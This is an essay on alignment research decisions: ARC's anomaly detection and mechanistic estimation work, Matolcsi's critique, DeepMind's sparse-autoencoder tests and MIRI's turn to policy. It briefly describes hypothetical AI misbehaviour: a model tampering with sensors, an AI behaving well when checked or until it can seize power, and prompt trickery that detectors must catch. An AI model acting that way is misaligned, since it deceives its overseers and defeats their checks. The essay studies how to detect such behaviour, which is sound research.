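In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues for pursuing ARC's approach even though he gives it only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. He thinks existing alignment methods are more likely to work in principle, but he worries that they would fail together. For example, very capable models might end up pursuing whatever gets rewarded in training, no matter how researchers adjust the details of that training. More people working on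 such adjustments wouldn't help then, but a separate approach might.

He concedes that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Kitcher's model also depends on the two approaches being independent, because moving people to B gains nothing if B fails whenever A does.

### ARC after the ELK contest

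ARC has changed its research goal twice since the contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes the first change, to mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC shifted its main focus from finding a reporter that answers questions honestly to finding an explanation of why the AI predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. In training, where nobody tampers with the sensors, the explanation should involve a diamond that stays where it is. If the AI later predicts the same picture for some other reason, the developers treat its plan as suspicious.

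The developers don't know which of the reasons in the explanation are good, so ARC proposed a cautious rule. Suppose the diamond appears safe in training because nobody tries to steal it (95% of cases), because a lock stops a thief (4.5%), or because of undetected tampering (0.5%). The developers are confident that bad reasons account for at most 1% of cases, so any set of reasons that explains at least 99% of them could be the complete set of good ones. If any of these sets fails to explain a new case, the rule flags that case.

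The rule flags a new case of tampering, because the first two reasons cover 99.5% of cases without it. It doesn't flag a case in which the lock stops a robber, because the other reasons cover only 95.5% without the lock. But if robberies had been rarer in training and the lock had accounted for only 0.4% of cases, the other reasons would still cover 99.6%, and the rule would flag a successful defense along with the tampering.

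ARC recognized this problem and suggested using several sensors. If a camera and a pressure plate both indicate that the diamond is there, the developers can look for the earliest common cause of the two readings. That cause is the diamond if it was actually protected, or the robber if the sensors were tampered with. ARC mostly put this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

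ARC said in advance how it would react to some failures. If anomaly detection proved unworkable, ARC would probably remain interested in the connection between explanations and honest answers. If it couldn't find explanations at all, it would suspect a more general obstacle to solving ELK. These statements don't specify what result would count as failure, or when.

Outside researchers have tested anomaly detection on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They thought the methods might be useful when the stakes are low. These results modestly support the basic idea but fall far short of the worst-case guarantee ARC wanted.

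### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its plans. He gave the full agenda roughly a 0% chance of working and reported that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. ARC supported him in writing up his objections and later recommended the piece to its readers.

Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate tampering from honest but unusual behavior. If a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, the diamond stays in the vault, but not for the usual reason. He expected false alarms even when a robber only used a new type of drill. He also pointed out that an AI that behaves well until it can seize power might be acting for its usual reason throughout, which is to gain power.

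Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and its weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation has to accept some such facts. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, it is useless for catching deception. Matolcsi didn't see how to tell which facts to accept, or how to keep the search for explanations from wasting effort on theories the model itself hasn't learned, such as deriving a theory of gravity from the facts that apples fall and the moon orbits the Earth.

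An ARC researcher first replied that a framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable even if these plans for using it failed. After more discussion, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic alignment application could avoid the question of brute facts.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC described a bolder aim, which is to explain everything about a purely computational system. ARC used to think the value of a queen in chess might be a brute fact, but no longer does. It now accepts brute facts only about data from the outside world, and prefers simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also expects to learn one explanation of the whole network during training, so it no longer plans to ration effort among different behaviors.

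The researcher admitted that this makes the task larger. It also means that if ARC can't explain a network that plays chess or sorts numbers, it can't dismiss the unexplained part as a brute fact, which would have been a form of monster-barring. Matolcsi, the best-informed critic of the new answer, thanked the researcher but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

### Estimating behavior from weights

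ARC's second change gave it a way to measure progress. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) acknowledges that earlier work had no particular benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. The new goal is to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance that all three occur is

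10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random testing would need around 10¹⁸ samples to find a case where all the events occur together. Someone who knew that the events were independent could estimate the probability of each one separately, using about three million samples in total. ARC hopes to find structure like this automatically, in a form that an algorithm can use even if no person can understand it.

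The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC uses without a formal definition. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs checked. A sampling method would estimate 1. A mechanistic method with no further information would count only those 100 inputs and leave its estimate for the others at 0. Strange as this seems, it avoids extrapolating from the checked inputs because a deceptive AI would also behave well on every input its developers happened to check. The estimate for the other inputs should rise only if the network's structure gives a reason to expect the same behavior on them.

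By 2026 ARC had met its benchmark for one kind of network. The result appears in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), and ARC summarizes it in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The paper's algorithm starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their means and how they vary together, and uses the weights to calculate how those statistics change at each layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare outputs, where sampling is weakest. In practice it was often slower than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimized it for real hardware.

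The basic method dates from 2022, but ARC says it found the details that make it accurate only after it adopted the goal of beating sampling. The new goal clearly helped, but the result covers only networks with random weights, before any training. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, in which each step of training would be the inductive step. The danger, which Lakatos saw in Carnap's urns, is that researchers solve a series of tractable problems and never return to the original one.

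Trained networks are much harder, even tiny ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a public collection of small networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less understands one with 32 parameters, which is right 98.5% of the time. ARC has also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters, which is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what several of the neurons do and built a better network by hand, but it couldn't use this work to produce an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling. ARC has made this a public challenge, which gives critics something specific to check.

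In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC wrote that ARC's plan still needed, among other things, a way to identify the structure that training adds to a network and use it to improve the estimates. ARC had no non-trivial example of this that it fully understood. The researcher wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

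ARC plans to find this structure by watching training as it happens, partly because the finished weights alone probably won't always reveal it. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, no method that reads only the finished weights would work in the worst case. Watching training avoids relying on the finished weights alone, but a company that has already trained its base model might have to start again.

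Anomaly detection is now an optional part of ARC's plan. A researcher at ARC couldn't explain how it would work and suspected that nobody else there could either, though many colleagues remained optimistic. It was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tried to understand why networks perform well. The researcher also considered the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of the agenda. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* made the related point that a complete account of a network's computation wouldn't determine which parts matter for serving human purposes.

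Researchers can easily ignore a warning sign that has no deadline, and Feyerabend made a similar complaint about Lakatos's test. Christiano comes closer to setting a deadline in *Returning to ARC*. He calls ARC's current agenda a specific, falsifiable bet and sees a significant probability that, if it fails, ARC will find out within 6–12 months. He thinks good explanations of network behavior very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He also told a reader that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

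### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a quicker decision in March 2025. It had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary and are trained to reconstruct a model's activations from as few dictionary entries as possible. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to a concept people can recognize, such as anger or a French word.

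To find out whether sparse autoencoders were worth more work, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with kinds of trickery absent from the training data. They expected a detector built from a few of the autoencoder's dictionary entries to generalize better because it would rely on the relevant concept and ignore accidental patterns. It did worse than a linear probe, which learns a weight for each number in the activation and adds up the weighted numbers. Linear probes worked very well and took little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being.

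In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of detector on 113 datasets. They found that simple methods could also match the apparent advantages of autoencoders in other uses, such as spotting poor-quality data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results repeatedly fooled them until they looked for a stronger method to compare against. They had wanted autoencoders to win, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the negative result. The two studies share some authors, though, so they aren't fully independent.

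A critic of the DeepMind test thought its negative result was evidence against interpretability more generally in that setting, but weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. In the critic's view, the team had tested whether a detector generalizes better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts. The team had also become less confident in its reasons for expecting better generalization. The faulty assumption may therefore have been that understandable detectors generalize better, rather than that autoencoders find real concepts.

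Other researchers restricted the claim. *Position* (2025) argues that autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, and that the negative results all come from tasks where people already know the concept. This restriction follows from how the tools work, although it could also be an excuse for past failures. A linear probe needs labeled examples, which nobody can provide for an unknown concept. The restricted claim is also testable.

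In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three found only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, autoencoders with important parts left random did about as well as fully trained ones at picking out known concepts and at editing a model's behavior. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. An autoencoder may still suggest ideas that researchers can check in other ways, but these results weaken the case for the one use that the defenders still supported.

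### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, spent years on the mathematics of ideal agents, which led to the 2015 paper on corrigibility. In 2018 Soares announced new research directions and a policy of keeping most results private by default, to avoid speeding up the development of dangerous AI. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that this newer research had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort.

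MIRI then looked for other technical approaches, but in January 2024 it announced that its priorities were policy, public communication and research, in that order. It thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also made MIRI more hopeful that people would listen. The researchers working on the foundations of agency left later that year, and MIRI built up a team to work on technical questions in governance, such as how countries could verify a halt.

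MIRI had kept most of its newer research secret, so outsiders couldn't examine the failure or tell whether someone else might have repaired the approach. They had to rely on the judgment of two people who were already pessimistic. Others could still build on the published work on agents, as Thornley's work on shutdown shows.

Christiano is more hopeful about technical work and more doubtful about a long halt. In *Returning to ARC* he writes that a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve, even after dramatic evidence of danger, and that a delay of months or a few years is more likely. He expects that period to be chaotic, with most people occupied by urgent problems. If existing methods have failed by then, somebody will need a new approach, and he would rather have it partly developed in advance. MIRI's policy work could still provide the time to finish it.

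### Comparing the decisions

| | ARC | Google DeepMind's team | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure condition set in advance | None in 2022, but later a benchmark and a rough time limit | A practical test, though with no published threshold | None made public |
| Alternative available | A more measurable goal within the same approach | Linear probes, for detecting known concepts | Policy and communication, but no technical replacement |
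| What it kept | The search for explanations, and the 2022 estimation method | Other interpretability research | Its view of the central difficulty, and a smaller research effort |

Google DeepMind's team had the easiest decision because two methods did the same job, so it could compare their scores and adopt the better one immediately. ARC has no comparable alternative. Random sampling could replace its approach only for measuring ordinary behavior, and it can't detect a catastrophe that never appears in the sample. If ARC misses its benchmark, it will still have to judge whether the approach is hopeless or only unfinished, but it will have better evidence than it had in 2022.

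Kitcher's model helps separate reasons that apply to everyone from those that don't. The DeepMind team's result is a good reason to stop using autoencoders to detect known concepts wherever a linear probe does better, but not a reason for everyone to stop studying them, especially people looking for unknown concepts. Matolcsi's departure isn't a reason for everyone to stop either, since he thought ARC's work might produce a useful technique even if the full plan failed.

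MIRI's main reason for stopping is its view that no alignment research can succeed in time. If that is right, dividing people among several approaches doesn't help, and nearly all of them should work on delaying AI instead. Researchers who continue technical work therefore need to disagree with MIRI about how hard the problem is or how much time remains, or expect a delay to give them time to finish.
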